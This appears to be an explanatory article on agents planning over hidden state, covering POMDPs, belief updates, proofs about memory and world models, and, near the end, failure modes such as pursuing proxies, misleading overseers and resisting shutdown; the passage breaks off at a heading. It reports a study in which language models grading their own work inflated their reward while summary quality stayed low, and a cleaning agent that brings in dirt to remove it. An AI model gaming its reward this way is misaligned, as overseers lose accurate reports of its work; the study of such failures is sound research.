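# How agents that plan over hidden state fail, and what the evidence shows

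## Reflex agents, planning agents and hidden state

In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Examples include a thermostat, a chess program, a warehouse robot and a language model that runs commands on a computer. Some agents only react to what their sensors currently show. Others also estimate what their sensors do not currently show, predict the result of each possible action, and choose the action that best serves a goal. These agents can handle situations where reacting is not enough, but they can also fail in new ways, by planning from a wrong estimate or by planning well towards a goal their designer did not intend.

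An *observation* is what the agent receives through its sensors or other inputs at one step (older texts say "percept"). *Hidden state* means the facts about the environment that matter to the outcome but that the current observation does not reveal. *Partial observability* is the condition in which some of the environment's state is hidden. It is always relative to an observer, so a robot's camera may miss something that its operator can see, or the reverse.

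### Four kinds of agent

The usual classification of agents comes from *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995). The chapter begins with a table-driven agent, which stores every observation it has received and looks up the whole sequence in a table that lists the right action for each possible history. This agent would behave exactly as its designer wanted, but nobody could build it, because the table would need about $35^{100}$ entries for chess alone. The four practical designs are ways to produce the same behaviour, or close to it, with a short program.

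A *simple reflex agent* stores a set of condition–action rules and nothing about the past. At each step it follows the rule that fits the current observation. The textbook example is an automated taxi that brakes whenever the brake lights of the car in front come on. This works only when the current observation is enough to decide what to do. On older cars, whose tail lights vary in layout, one camera image does not always show whether the car in front is braking, so the taxi has to compare the image with the previous frame.

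A *model-based reflex agent* also carries *internal state* from one step to the next. When the taxi's camera is not on the rear-view mirror, the taxi can't see cars in the next lane, but it needs to know where they are to change lanes safely. To keep track of them, the program needs to encode how the world changes by itself (an overtaking car will be closer than it was a moment ago) and how the taxi's own actions affect the world. It then applies rules to the updated state, still without comparing possible futures.

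A *goal-based agent* does compare them. It stores a description of desirable situations and uses a *world model*, which predicts what happens next given the present state and an action, to find actions that lead there. Russell and Norvig point out that in a reflex agent, the designer has already worked out the correct action for each case. When it starts to rain, a goal-based taxi needs only one new fact about its brakes to adjust all the relevant behaviour, whereas the designer of a reflex taxi has to rewrite many rules. A *utility-based agent* also assigns a number to each outcome, so it can trade speed against safety, or weigh the importance of a goal against the chance of reaching it. The term *planning agent* covers both goal-based and utility-based agents.

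Outside observers judge all these programs by a performance measure, and an agent can score well on it without containing any representation of it. Such a measure can reward the wrong behavior. In an example from a footnote in the chapter, a clever cleaning agent scored on the amount of dirt it cleans up will bring in a load of dirt each morning in order to remove it.

Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Agents and Environments*, instead divide every agent's controller into two functions. One computes the new memory from the old memory and the current observation, and the other computes the action from the same two inputs. The agent's memory is therefore its only access to its past. How far ahead the agent plans is a separate matter. *Agent Design Space*, from the same book, lists options from no planning, through planning one step or a fixed number of steps ahead, to planning without end. An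 agent can therefore have plenty of memory without planning ahead. A chess agent can plan many moves ahead with hardly any memory, because every piece is in view.

### A blind corner as a POMDP

A delivery robot nears a blind corner. A person is standing just behind the corner with probability 0.2. The robot's sensor detects a person 90% of the time when one is there, and gives a false alarm 10% of the time when nobody is. Going round the corner is worth 1 if the way is clear and −100 if it is not. Waiting is worth 0 and ends the episode. The robot can also stay where it is and take another reading.

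The standard model for problems of this kind is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, which connected earlier work in operations research to artificial intelligence, build it from six parts:

- $S$, the set of possible states. Here there are two: person, no person.
- $A$, the set of actions: go, wait, look.
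- $T(s,a,s')$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Looking changes nothing, on the assumption that anyone behind the corner stays put.
- $R(s,a)$, the expected immediate reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$: 1 or −100 for going, 0 for waiting, and for the moment 0 for looking.
- $\Omega$, the set of observations: a clear reading or a detection.
- $O(s',a,o)$, the probability of observation $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$. For looking, these are the sensor's 90% and 10%.

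The sets $S$ and $A$ with the functions $T$ and $R$ make up an ordinary Markov decision process, in which the agent always knows the current state. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.) $\Omega$ and $O$ describe the observations the agent gets instead when the state is hidden. The agent's task is to maximise the expected sum of rewards, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 that shrinks later rewards. The expected sum is the same if, instead of discounting, the run has a probability $1-\gamma$ of stopping at each step, so $\gamma = 0.99$ corresponds to runs of 100 steps on average. The corner takes only a few readings, so the figures here leave discounting out.

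A POMDP treats gathering information like any other action. In general, every action both changes the world and tells the agent something. Stopping to ask the way takes time, for example, and Kaelbling and colleagues remark that a robot can learn it is in a dead end by crashing.

### The belief state and its update

A *belief state* is a probability for each possible hidden state, given everything the agent has observed and done so far. (Poole and Mackworth use the phrase for any memory whatever; the narrower sense is the usual one for POMDPs.) If $b$ is the old belief state, then after action $a$ and observation $o$ Bayes' rule gives the new one:

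$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

The sum updates the old probabilities to account for the action's effects. The factor $O$ then weights each state by how likely it was to produce the observation, and the denominator rescales the results so they add up to 1.

Nobody moves at the corner, so only the readings change the probabilities, which start at 0.2 for a person and 0.8 for no person. A clear reading multiplies the probability of a person by 0.1 and the probability of no person by 0.9, giving 0.02 and 0.72. The probability of a person is then 0.02/0.74, or 2.7%, and going is worth 0.973 − 2.703 = −1.73. A second clear reading changes the two weights to 0.002 and 0.648, which lowers the probability of a person to 0.31% and raises the value of going to 0.69.

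| Readings so far | Probability of a person | Value of going |
|---|---|---|
| none | 20% | −19.2 |
| one clear | 2.7% | −1.73 |
| two clear | 0.31% | 0.69 |
| three clear | 0.03% | 0.97 |
| one clear, one detection | 20% | −19.2 |

Going beats waiting once the risk is below 1 in 101. The calculation assumes that the sensor's errors are independent from one reading to the next. If a pillar blocks the sensor's view of the person, further readings will miss them too. The risk then stays at 2.7%, and the value of going is −1.73 rather than the 0.69 the robot computed.

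When the agent moves, the $T$ term in the formula also affects the probabilities. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in a corridor of four cells, where the third is the goal and the other three look identical. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the robot west. The robot starts with a probability of one third on each of cells 1, 2 and 4. After it moves east once and doesn't see the goal, these become 0.100, 0.450 and 0.450. After a second such move, they are 0.100, 0.164 and 0.736. The observation was the same each time, but the robot is now probably in cell 4, because it would probably have reached the goal by then if it had started in cell 1 or 2.

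Combining prediction with sensing in this way is called filtering. *Acting with Reasoning*, a section from an earlier edition of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, places filtering between two extremes. At one extreme, a robot ignores its sensors and relies on prediction alone, as sailors did with dead reckoning, but slipping wheels add a little error at every step until the estimate is useless. At the other, the robot reacts to its sensors and predicts nothing.

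The belief state is central to the theory because, if it is computed correctly, the agent can discard its history of actions and observations. More detail about that history would not improve the agent's knowledge of the current state or raise its expected reward. The belief update uses $T$ and $O$, so this guarantee no longer holds if either is wrong.

An agent needs the full set of probabilities, not just a single best guess. At the corner, "no person" is the most probable state before the robot has taken any reading, so a robot that acted only on the most probable state would go immediately, with an expected value of −19.2.

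### Memory without planning

A simple reflex agent at the corner has one rule for a clear reading. If the rule is "go", the robot goes after the first clear reading, and its average result from the start is −1.28. If the rule is anything else, it never goes and gets 0 at best. A robot that looks twice and goes only when both readings are clear averages 0.45. It has to look again after the first clear reading and go after the second, which no fixed rule from observation to action allows, because the two readings are identical.

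Randomness helps a little, as Kaelbling and colleagues note for memoryless agents in general, because the agent can then act differently in situations that look alike. Suppose the robot gives up at the first detection and, after each clear reading, goes with probability 1 in 11 and otherwise looks again. If looking carries no penalty, it averages 0.16, which is better than any fixed reflex rule but only about a third of the average for a robot that takes two readings and remembers them.

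The memory can be very small. Because the sensor errs equally often in both directions, a detection exactly cancels a clear reading, and the belief state depends only on the lead of clear readings over detections. A robot that stores this one number and goes when it reaches two needs no probabilities and no world model. In the textbook classification it is a reflex agent with internal state. (Mathematicians have proved more general results about when an agent needs memory.)

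The same thing happens in the best-known toy POMDP, the tiger problem. An agent faces two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a reward. Opening the right door gives a reward of 10, opening the tiger's door gives −100, and listening gives −1 and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. Kaelbling and colleagues solved the problem over the continuous space of belief states and found that, for an agent starting with no idea where the tiger is, the solution can be written as a small graph. Each node specifies an action and each observation leads to another node, so the agent doesn't need to represent a probability while it runs. It listens until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, and then opens the opposite door.

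How much the agent must store depends on its sensor. When the accuracy of listening falls from 85% to 65%, the required lead rises from two to five, and the graph grows too. The size of the problem sets no known limit on the size of the best graph. Counting is enough in the corner and tiger problems because both are tiny and symmetrical.

### What lookahead adds

A designer who programs the robot to go at a lead of two gets that number by comparing possible futures. After one clear reading, going is worth −1.73 and waiting is worth 0. If the robot looks again, the chance of a second clear reading is 0.65/0.74, or 88%, and going would then be worth 0.69. Otherwise the robot waits and gets 0. Looking again is therefore worth about 0.61, before subtracting anything for the delay. To calculate that figure, the robot or its designer has to consider observations that have not happened yet and what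 the robot would do after each of them.

How far ahead the agent plans also matters. Before any reading, a plan to look once and then decide is worth 0, because neither result would make going worthwhile. An agent that considers only one reading ahead therefore has no reason to look, while an agent that considers two finds a plan worth 0.45. Similarly, in the tiger problem, listening is the best first action in every belief state when two or three steps are left, and opening a door first becomes worthwhile only when four or more are left.

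If looking carried no penalty, some longer series of readings would always help a little, and the robot would never set off. A penalty for each look gives the problem a definite answer. If the penalty is above about 0.26, the robot should not start looking. Between roughly 0.22 and 0.26, it should go at a lead of two, and below that it should wait for a lead of three or more. A stored count is still enough in every case, but the number to count to changes with the penalty, and the counter contains nothing that could work out the new number.

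### Planning at run time and optimisation in training

When people call an agent a planner, they can easily confuse two things: a computation that the agent carries out when it acts, and an optimisation over many future steps that somebody carried out earlier and whose result the agent simply executes.

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, has names for both arrangements. Alver and Precup (2022), in *A Look at Value-Based Decision-Time vs. Background Planning Methods Across Different Settings*, describe decision-time planning as running a model forward from the current state to choose one action. In background planning, the agent uses simulated experience to improve a stored estimate of how good each action is in each state, then consults only that estimate when it acts. They proved that the simplest versions of the two perform equally well once their models are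 good enough, meaning that the best plan in the model is also best in the real environment. They expected a difference with neural networks, because simulated experience from an early, inaccurate model can do lasting damage to the stored estimates, whereas a decision-time planner updates its estimates only from real experience. In their experiments, decision-time planning performed as well as background planning or better.

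If a planner solves the blind corner and records its choice for every possible lead in a lookup table, a robot that only reads the table will behave exactly like the planner, including any mistakes the planner made. An observer could not tell whether the planner or the table was in control, however long they watched the robot at this corner.

They come apart when something changes. Shah (2018), in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, imagines two tic-tac-toe players, one that searches through the possible continuations of the game and one that reads its moves from a table. They play identically until someone reverses the rules so that three in a row loses. The searching player, which takes the rules as an input, still plays perfectly, and the table loses to almost anyone. At the corner, suppose the sensor deteriorates from 90% accuracy to 70%. A planner with the new figure would wait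 for a lead of four. The table still sends the robot round at a lead of two, where the risk is now 4.4% and going is worth −3.43. (A planner that nobody told about the sensor would do the same.)

An agent without a search procedure may still have goals worth worrying about. Shimi (2020), in *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, explored the idea that goal-directed behaviour corresponds to learning with a world model, and habit to learning without one. The distinction comes from psychology, where habits are triggered by a stimulus and goal-directed behaviour is controlled by knowledge of consequences. Shah replied in a comment that strong systems trained without a model still seem fairly goal-directed, naming OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which play Dota 2 and StarCraft II, and the board-game program AlphaZero with its search switched off. Shah sees a smooth spectrum between habit and goal-directed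 behaviour. In the discussion of the tic-tac-toe example, Shah also observed that the table's moves were selected from all the possible ones according to some goal, but that this goal need not be inside the system.

The *lookahead horizon* is the number of future steps whose results count when an action is chosen or trained. A network that maps each input straight to an output may have a horizon of zero when it runs but thousands of steps in training, if training rewarded actions for their much later results. A network with no planner inside it may therefore still act in ways that serve a distant goal. Seeing a network do this under familiar conditions does not show that it plans, or that it would find a new route to the goal if the old one closed.

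### The failures and the evidence on them

Researchers have described several ways in which agents that pursue goals under partial observability can fail. Some concern the agent alone, and others involve the *overseer*, the person or system that judges, rewards or can stop it:

- pursuing a proxy for the intended goal
- controlling observations instead of the world
- exploiting errors in the agent's own world model
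- misleading an overseer
- resisting shutdown

The evidence ranges from proofs and formal models to controlled experiments, tests of trained networks and reports of incidents.

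## Proofs about when an agent needs memory and a world model

At the blind corner, a robot that stored one number did better than any robot that reacted only to its latest reading. Researchers have proved much more general results, first about memory and more recently about world models. The memory results concern *policies*, which are rules for choosing actions. A *memoryless policy* uses only the current observation, as a simple reflex agent does. It can be deterministic, with one action for each observation, or random, with fixed probabilities for the actions at each observation.

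### What an agent loses without memory

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan showed in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (1994) that hiding the difference between two states can reduce an agent's reward by any amount. In their example, two states look the same, but action A is right in one and action B is right in the other. The right action earns a reward of $R$ and moves the agent to the other state. The wrong action earns a reward of $-R$ and leaves the agent where it is. An agent that can see the state therefore alternates between A and B and earns $R$ at every step.

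A deterministic memoryless policy repeats the same action forever because the observation never changes. At best, the agent earns $R$ once, moves to the other state, and loses $R$ at every step after that. With $R = 1$ and a discount factor of 0.9, its total is −8, compared with 10 for an agent that sees the state. The gap grows without limit as $R$ increases. An agent that picks A or B with equal probability averages 0, which closes a little under half of the gap.

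Memory recovers most of the rest. An agent that alternates between A and B, without knowing its starting state, makes at most one mistake and totals at least 8. It never receives an informative observation, but its belief state becomes certain after one action. After taking A, for example, the agent is always in the state where B is right, because it either was already there and stayed or has just arrived from the other state.

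*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) gives a similar example with a goal to reach. The environment has three states, and the first two look identical. To reach the third, the goal, the agent has to take one action in the first state and a different one in the second. A deterministic memoryless policy takes the same action in both, so the agent never reaches the goal. An agent that chooses at random reaches it with probability 1, taking four steps on average if a wrong action changes nothing, and six if a wrong action in the second state sends it back to the first. An agent that remembers its first action gets there in two steps.

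*Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2015) proves that a memoryless agent needs only a limited amount of randomness in any POMDP. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) cites experiments that cast doubt on whether randomising usually helps, and suggests that the answer depends on how the observations relate to the hidden states. It also cites a proof that a deterministic policy with a long enough record of recent observations can come arbitrarily close to the best deterministic policy.

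Without memory, even defining the best policy is hard. In an ordinary Markov decision process, one policy is best from every state. Singh and colleagues showed that this fails for memoryless policies when the agent cannot tell some states apart. Changing what the agent does at one observation can raise the value of a second observation and lower the value of a third, because it changes which hidden states are likely when the agent sees each of them. Singh and colleagues recommended comparing memoryless policies by their average reward per step.

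Standard learning algorithms also have trouble with hidden state. Singh and colleagues examined TD(0), which estimates the value of an observation from the immediate reward and the estimated value of the next observation. In one example, two observations both lead, without reward, to the same third observation. That third observation can come from either of two hidden states, one of which reliably gives a reward of 2 at the next step. TD(0) assigns the first two observations equal values, although only one of them reliably leads to the reward.

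These proofs describe worst cases. *Learning Policies with External Memory* points out that memoryless policies do fairly well in many partially observable problems. The proofs rule out a general guarantee that performance will decline gradually as the designer hides more of the state.

### Why the best memoryless policy is hard to find

A designer might accept the loss and look for the best policy that needs no memory. Littman proved in 1994 that this search is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a huge class of search problems for which nobody has found one. (In the jargon, it would show that P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.)

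Searching for a memoryless policy is hard because one action has to serve every hidden state that shares an observation, so the agent can't choose an action for each state separately. The number of policies alone doesn't explain the difficulty. With 50 observations and 4 actions there are $4^{50}$ deterministic memoryless policies, or about $10^{30}$, but an ordinary Markov decision process with 50 states and 4 actions has just as many, and efficient methods exist for solving it.

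Proofs of hardness often translate a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a POMDP, as Lusena and colleagues (2001) do in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. A 3SAT puzzle is a list of clauses such as "*x* or *y* or not *z*". The question is whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies every clause.

In a simple translation of the puzzle, the agent walks through the clauses one at a time. At each step it observes only the name of a variable and answers "true" or "false". If the answer satisfies the current clause, the agent moves on to the next clause. Otherwise it meets the next variable in the same clause, and after three failures there it is stuck forever. A deterministic memoryless policy must give the same answer every time it meets the same variable, so it amounts to one assignment of truth values. It reaches the end exactly when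 that assignment solves the puzzle. The difficulty comes entirely from the lack of memory, because an agent that counts its steps can call *x* true in one clause and false in another, which makes the task trivial.

Lusena and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can even approximate the best memoryless policy, or find a memoryless policy that does at least as well as the average of all of them.

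Allowing random policies does not make the search for the best policy easier. Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2011), in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*, proved that this search is NP-hard even for a "blind" agent, which observes nothing and draws every action from one fixed set of probabilities.

### Why the belief state is enough, and what it costs

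A correct belief state $b$ can replace the agent's history because it contains all the information from that history that is relevant to the next decision. The expected immediate reward of action $a$ is $\sum_s b(s)R(s,a)$. The probability of each next observation depends only on $b$ and $a$, and Bayes' rule gives the next belief state from $b$, $a$ and the observation.

The belief states therefore behave like the states of an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP). Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023) call this the *belief MDP* in *Decision-making under uncertainty*. Since an ordinary MDP needs no memory beyond the current state, a rule that maps belief states to actions is enough for a POMDP.

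The belief MDP has infinitely many states, because even with two hidden states, the probability assigned to one of them can be any number from 0 to 1. Planning over a fixed number of steps leaves a finite number of plans, but that number grows very quickly with the number of steps. In the tiger problem, which has only two doors, a complete five-step plan specifies an action now and another after every possible series of sounds. That makes 31 choices among three actions, so there are $3^{31}$ possible plans, or about 600 trillion. Algorithms can discard most of them without evaluating them, but no known method avoids explosive growth in every case.

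The belief state can also be too large to write down. If thirty yes-or-no facts describe an environment, it has about a billion possible states, and the agent needs a probability for each.

*Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* cites a 1987 result by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis that finding the best policy for a POMDP is PSPACE-complete when the number of steps is fixed in advance. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a modest amount of storage, however long it takes, and most computer scientists think its hardest problems are harder than those in NP. With no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can find the best policy for every POMDP.

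Limiting an agent's memory makes the problem decidable, but the resulting policies may fall short of the best. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete*, studied whether an agent can reach a target with probability arbitrarily close to 1. This question is undecidable in general but NP-complete for agents with a small fixed amount of memory, so it is still hard in the worst case.

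Practical agents therefore rely on approximations. *A Survey of POMDP Solution Techniques* lists several kinds of internal state, including a fixed window of recent observations, a recurrent neural network (which carries numbers forward from one step to the next), a small finite-state machine and the belief state. Only the belief state requires the agent to know a model of the environment, so an agent may need memory without needing a world model.

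### Brooks's case against internal models

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in "Intelligence without representation" (1991) that agents can do without internal models. According to *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), Brooks held that the world is its own best model and that all intelligent behaviour can emerge from loops of perception and action. For example, a robot can look at a door again instead of predicting whether it is open.

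Brooks's view is appealing partly because models take a lot of resources to build. *When Remembering and Planning are Worth it* (2026) notes that a good map lets an agent plan a route between any two places and find a new one when a barrier appears, but building the map takes time and sensing, and both may be scarce in a world that keeps changing. Brooks's view also has practical support, because agents trained without an explicit world model now perform a wide range of tasks, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge.

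### Reading a world model off an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues proved that an agent with broad enough competence must have learned how its environment works. Their theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the transition probabilities never change. The agent sees the current state at every step, and its policy is deterministic but may use the whole history.

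The agent also receives a goal, which may be a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between several sequences. For example, a robot's goal might be to get to the kitchen and then turn on the dishwasher. A goal's *depth* is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. An agent has failure rate $\delta$ up to depth $n$ if, for every goal of depth at most $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. With a failure rate of 0.1, an agent must succeed at least 45% of the time on a goal that the best possible agent would achieve half the time.

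Let $P$ be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. By Theorem 1, anyone who can query the agent with goals of depth up to $n$ (for $n$ above 1) can compute an estimate $\hat{P}$ that satisfies

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P = 0.5$, the largest possible error is:

| Failure rate | Goals up to depth 51 | Goals up to depth 501 |
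|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.033 |
| 0.5 | 0.141 | 0.045 |
| 0.9 | 0.316 | 0.100 |

An agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate must still have learned a fairly accurate world model if it keeps up that rate on goals with hundreds of stages.

The proof extracts the estimate by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot can press a button that opens a door 30% of the time, and consider 25 presses. The robot receives an either-or goal. It can start by pressing the button, and then it succeeds if the door opens at most $k$ times in the 25 trials. Or it can start by sounding its horn, and then it succeeds if the door opens more than $k$ times. The first action commits the robot to one side of the bet, so it shows which outcome the robot's policy treats as more likely. (Each trial contributes two sub-goals, getting back to press the button and seeing the result, and the opening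 action adds one more. That makes a depth of 51.)

The questioner raises $k$ from 0 until the agent switches to betting on "at most $k$". The chance of at most 6 openings is 34%, and of at most 7 is 51%, so a perfect agent switches when $k$ is 7. Dividing 7 by 25 gives an estimate of 0.28. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 may still bet on "more than 7", because its 49% chance of winning is more than nine tenths of 51%, but it has to switch at 8, which gives an estimate of 0.32. Either way the error is 0.02, well within the 0.097 that the theorem allows. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole transition function $T$. The agent needs to be competent only at this family of bets, not at every goal of the same depth.

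The guarantee is weak for rare events. With a failure rate of 0.1 and goals up to depth 51, the error bound for an event of probability 0.01 is 0.021, about twice the probability. An agent can meet the standard and still have learned almost nothing about such an event. At the blind corner, going was the right choice only when the risk was below 1 in 101, so an error of 0.021 would make the model useless for that decision.

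Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 random steps. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.066 with goals up to depth 10, and 0.034 with goals up to depth 50. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, yet the procedure still worked on average. These agents planned with an explicit learned model, which the procedure could not access. The experiment therefore tests how well the procedure recovers a model already known to exist. The claim that agents trained without an explicit model must also contain a model rests on the proof.

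The older "good regulator theorem" of Conant and Ashby (1970) is supposed to show something similar, that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that it shows only that, under strong assumptions, a controller that makes its environment as predictable as possible has a deterministic policy. The policy itself then counts as the model, even if it takes the same action in every state.

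### Agents that look only one step ahead

Theorem 1 requires goals with more than one stage, and Richens and colleagues showed in Theorem 2 that this requirement matters. They considered a myopic agent, which receives only goals that it must achieve with its next action and always picks the action most likely to achieve the goal. Nobody can use its policy to narrow down any individual transition probability.

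For each target, the policy shows only which action the agent considers best. The proof uses environments in which all actions have the same effect. Every choice is then equally good, so the observed policy is optimal whether the probability of reaching the target is 0, 1 or anything in between. The policy therefore can't be used to tell these environments apart.

Myopic choices still carry some information. If an optimal myopic agent presses the button instead of sounding its horn to open the door, then pressing is at least as likely to open it. But this could be true whether pressing works 1% of the time or 99% of the time. To choose the better side of a bet about many future trials, the agent has to know roughly how often pressing works.

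The theorem also does not show that a myopic agent has no world model. The agent could have a detailed one that its one-step choices never reveal.

### Random policies and hidden state

Richens and colleagues left open what happens when the agent cannot see the whole state. Cifuentes extended their result to agents that act at random and then to partially observable environments.

Random policies make the estimate less accurate. The bets reveal only which first action the agent takes more often. The extension requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tossed a fair coin between the two sides of every bet would have at least half the best possible chance of success, yet its choices would reveal nothing. For $P = 0.5$ and a failure rate of 0.1, Cifuentes's bound on the error is 0.189 at depth 51 and 0.046 at depth 501, compared with 0.105 and 0.033 for deterministic policies.

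The same bound holds when the environment is partially observable, even if every state looks the same and the agent can never tell where it is. This is possible because the goals in the proof have no deadline. In a finite environment where every state is reachable from every other, an agent that moves at random will eventually return to the button and press it as many times as the goal requires, without any observations. The only decision that matters is the first action, when the agent takes a side in the bet, and for that it needs to know how likely the door is to open.

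Cifuentes is frank about what this means. The best policy in the proof moves mostly at random, and its only reasoning is the arithmetic behind the first choice. The goals also refer to the true states of the environment, so an agent can achieve one without ever finding out. For goals stated in terms of observations, an agent in a world where everything looks the same could be optimal while knowing nothing about the transitions. (Goals of that kind raise safety problems of their own.)

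Finally, Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if delay carried a penalty. This is a serious restriction. Suppose that getting back to the button takes 20 correct moves in a row, with four options each time, and that any mistake sends the robot back to the start. A robot moving at random would need about a trillion attempts for every press. An agent that had to finish sooner would need to find its way, and the proof does not cover that case.

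The extension therefore shows less about hidden state than its title might suggest. It recovers the environment's transition probabilities, but it does not show that the agent keeps a belief state or any other estimate of which state it is in. The results on memoryless policies address the need for memory more directly, but they do not cover world models. None of these theorems establishes that a competent agent under partial observability must have both memory and a world model.

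Cifuentes also found that much simpler bets are enough when the agent is deterministic and sees the state. One such bet lets the robot choose between the door opening on the next press and the door staying shut for several presses in a row. If the door opens 30% of the time, it has a 34% chance of staying shut for three presses and a 24% chance of staying shut for four. A perfect agent therefore bets on the door staying shut when the alternative to opening is three presses, and on it opening when the alternative is four. From those two choices alone, we can infer that the probability of opening is between 0.276 and 0.318.

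### Models that are accurate only in places

Theorem 1 assumes that one failure rate applies to every goal in the test. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Models in Pieces* that this is unrealistic because a real agent is good at some things and bad at others. They prove that if a deterministic agent is not optimal and chooses actions based only on the current state and the goal, then for any failure rate below 1, the agent will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal.

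Small faults could have this effect because they compound. An agent that does 99% as well as possible at each of 500 independent stages has less than 1% of the best possible chance of completing them all. However, Lu and colleagues' proof does not cover agents that can use their whole history. Richens and colleagues allow this, and a long sequence of sub-goals often requires it, since the agent has to know which ones it has already completed.

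They instead certify one transition at a time. For each transition, they construct goals whose best achievable success rate depends on the probability of that transition and no other. If the agent does well on those goals, its choices can be used to estimate that probability, whatever it does elsewhere. In a comparison at depth 100, their error bound was 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 for Richens and colleagues' bound. The advantage depends on a low failure rate, because part of the new bound does not shrink as goals get deeper. That part is about 3 percentage points when $P = 0.5$ and the failure rate is 0.1.

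To decide whether an agent passes certification, the examiner must already know the true transition probability or have a good estimate of it from a simulator or recorded data. The examiner can therefore use the method to check an agent's knowledge against a trusted reference, but not to discover facts about an environment that only the agent understands.

Lu and colleagues also proved that behaviour alone can mislead. If an agent does badly on a set of goals in the real environment, an observer can construct a false model in which the same behaviour looks competent. An observer who assumes the agent is competent and looks for a world where its choices make sense could settle on that false model.

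They illustrated the difference in a simulated maze with 625 states. When they placed a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent consistently found near-optimal routes to the key and then to the door. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, the agent moved erratically and often got stuck in loops. This agent, too, planned with an explicit learned model, so the test shows that certification can locate the reliable parts of such a model.

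### Containing a model and consulting it

In these theorems, an agent "contains" a world model if someone else can compute the model from its choices. The agent need not do that computation or anything like it, and could be following a lookup table, as the robot at the blind corner does. If the table lists the horn when $k$ is 6 or less and the button when $k$ is 7 or more, anyone who reads it can work out that the door opens about 28% of the time. The table had to come from someone who knew about the door, or from a training process that was sensitive to how often it opened. Richens and colleagues note that their theorem establishes that the policy encodes a model, but leaves open whether the agent uses one to plan.

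The theorems therefore answer Brooks only in part. If his claim is that an intelligent agent needs no explicit representation that it looks up and reasons with, the lookup table is consistent with it. The theorems count against the more ambitious hope that designers could avoid the difficulty of learning how the world works by training a broadly competent agent without an explicit model. If such an agent succeeds, it will have learned the same information in some other form. The theorem does not cover a robot with one fixed task, because the proof depends on giving the agent many different goals. It also does not cover an agent in a world whose rules keep changing, where Brooks's advice to keep looking is most persuasive.

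Richens and colleagues suggest that overseers could extract a world model from a capable agent and use it to check whether plans are safe. The extracted model approximates the real environment, so it could help predict what a plan would do, but it would not necessarily show what the agent expects the plan to do or why the agent chose it. They also show that the same procedure recovers an agent's own, possibly mistaken, model if its choices are nearly optimal according to that model. But this result assumes that the agent has a model and acts on it. To test that assumption, researchers have to change what appears to be the agent's internal representation of the world and see whether its actions change to match, as some have done when looking for planning in trained networks.

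## Formal arguments about goals defined on what the agent observes

A designer can state a goal in terms of the world ("the floor is clean") or in terms of the agent's observations ("the camera shows a clean floor"). Goals about observations are easier to program because observations are all the agent's software receives. But the agent can then meet the goal by changing either the world or its sensor readings, and a planning agent will pick whichever it predicts will score higher. Researchers call tampering with the signal *wireheading*, after experiments in 1954 in which rats neglected food to press a bar that sent current into the reward centre of their brains.

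Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, give a short proof for a POMDP in which the reward depends only on the observation and lies between 0 and 1. Suppose one action always produces an observation worth 1, whatever the hidden state. Every honest action, meaning one that affects observations only by changing the world, earns at most $r_{\text{task}}$ on average, which is less than 1. An agent that manipulates at every step collects $1/(1-\gamma)$ in total, and no policy can do better. An agent that starts with an honest action gets at most $r_{\text{task}}$ now and $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ later. Manipulating first is therefore ahead by at least

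$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \left(r_{\text{task}} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right) = 1 - r_{\text{task}}$$

If honest work earns a reward of at most 0.6 per step, the agent gets at least 0.4 less from each honest step than from manipulation, however much it discounts future reward. The proof assumes that the manipulation always works and that nobody can take it away.

Africa and Ting also trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do a task and grade their own answers, with the grade used as the reward. On one-sentence news summaries, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while the measured quality of its summaries stayed near 0.05. When the reward came from an outside score, quality was about 0.20. Some of the inflation was overconfidence, since grades for summaries exceeded quality by about 0.55 even when they had no effect on the reward. When the grades set the reward, the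 gap was about 0.92. The result doesn't show that the models planned to cheat, because training reinforces high grades whether or not a model foresees their effect on its reward.

### The delusion box

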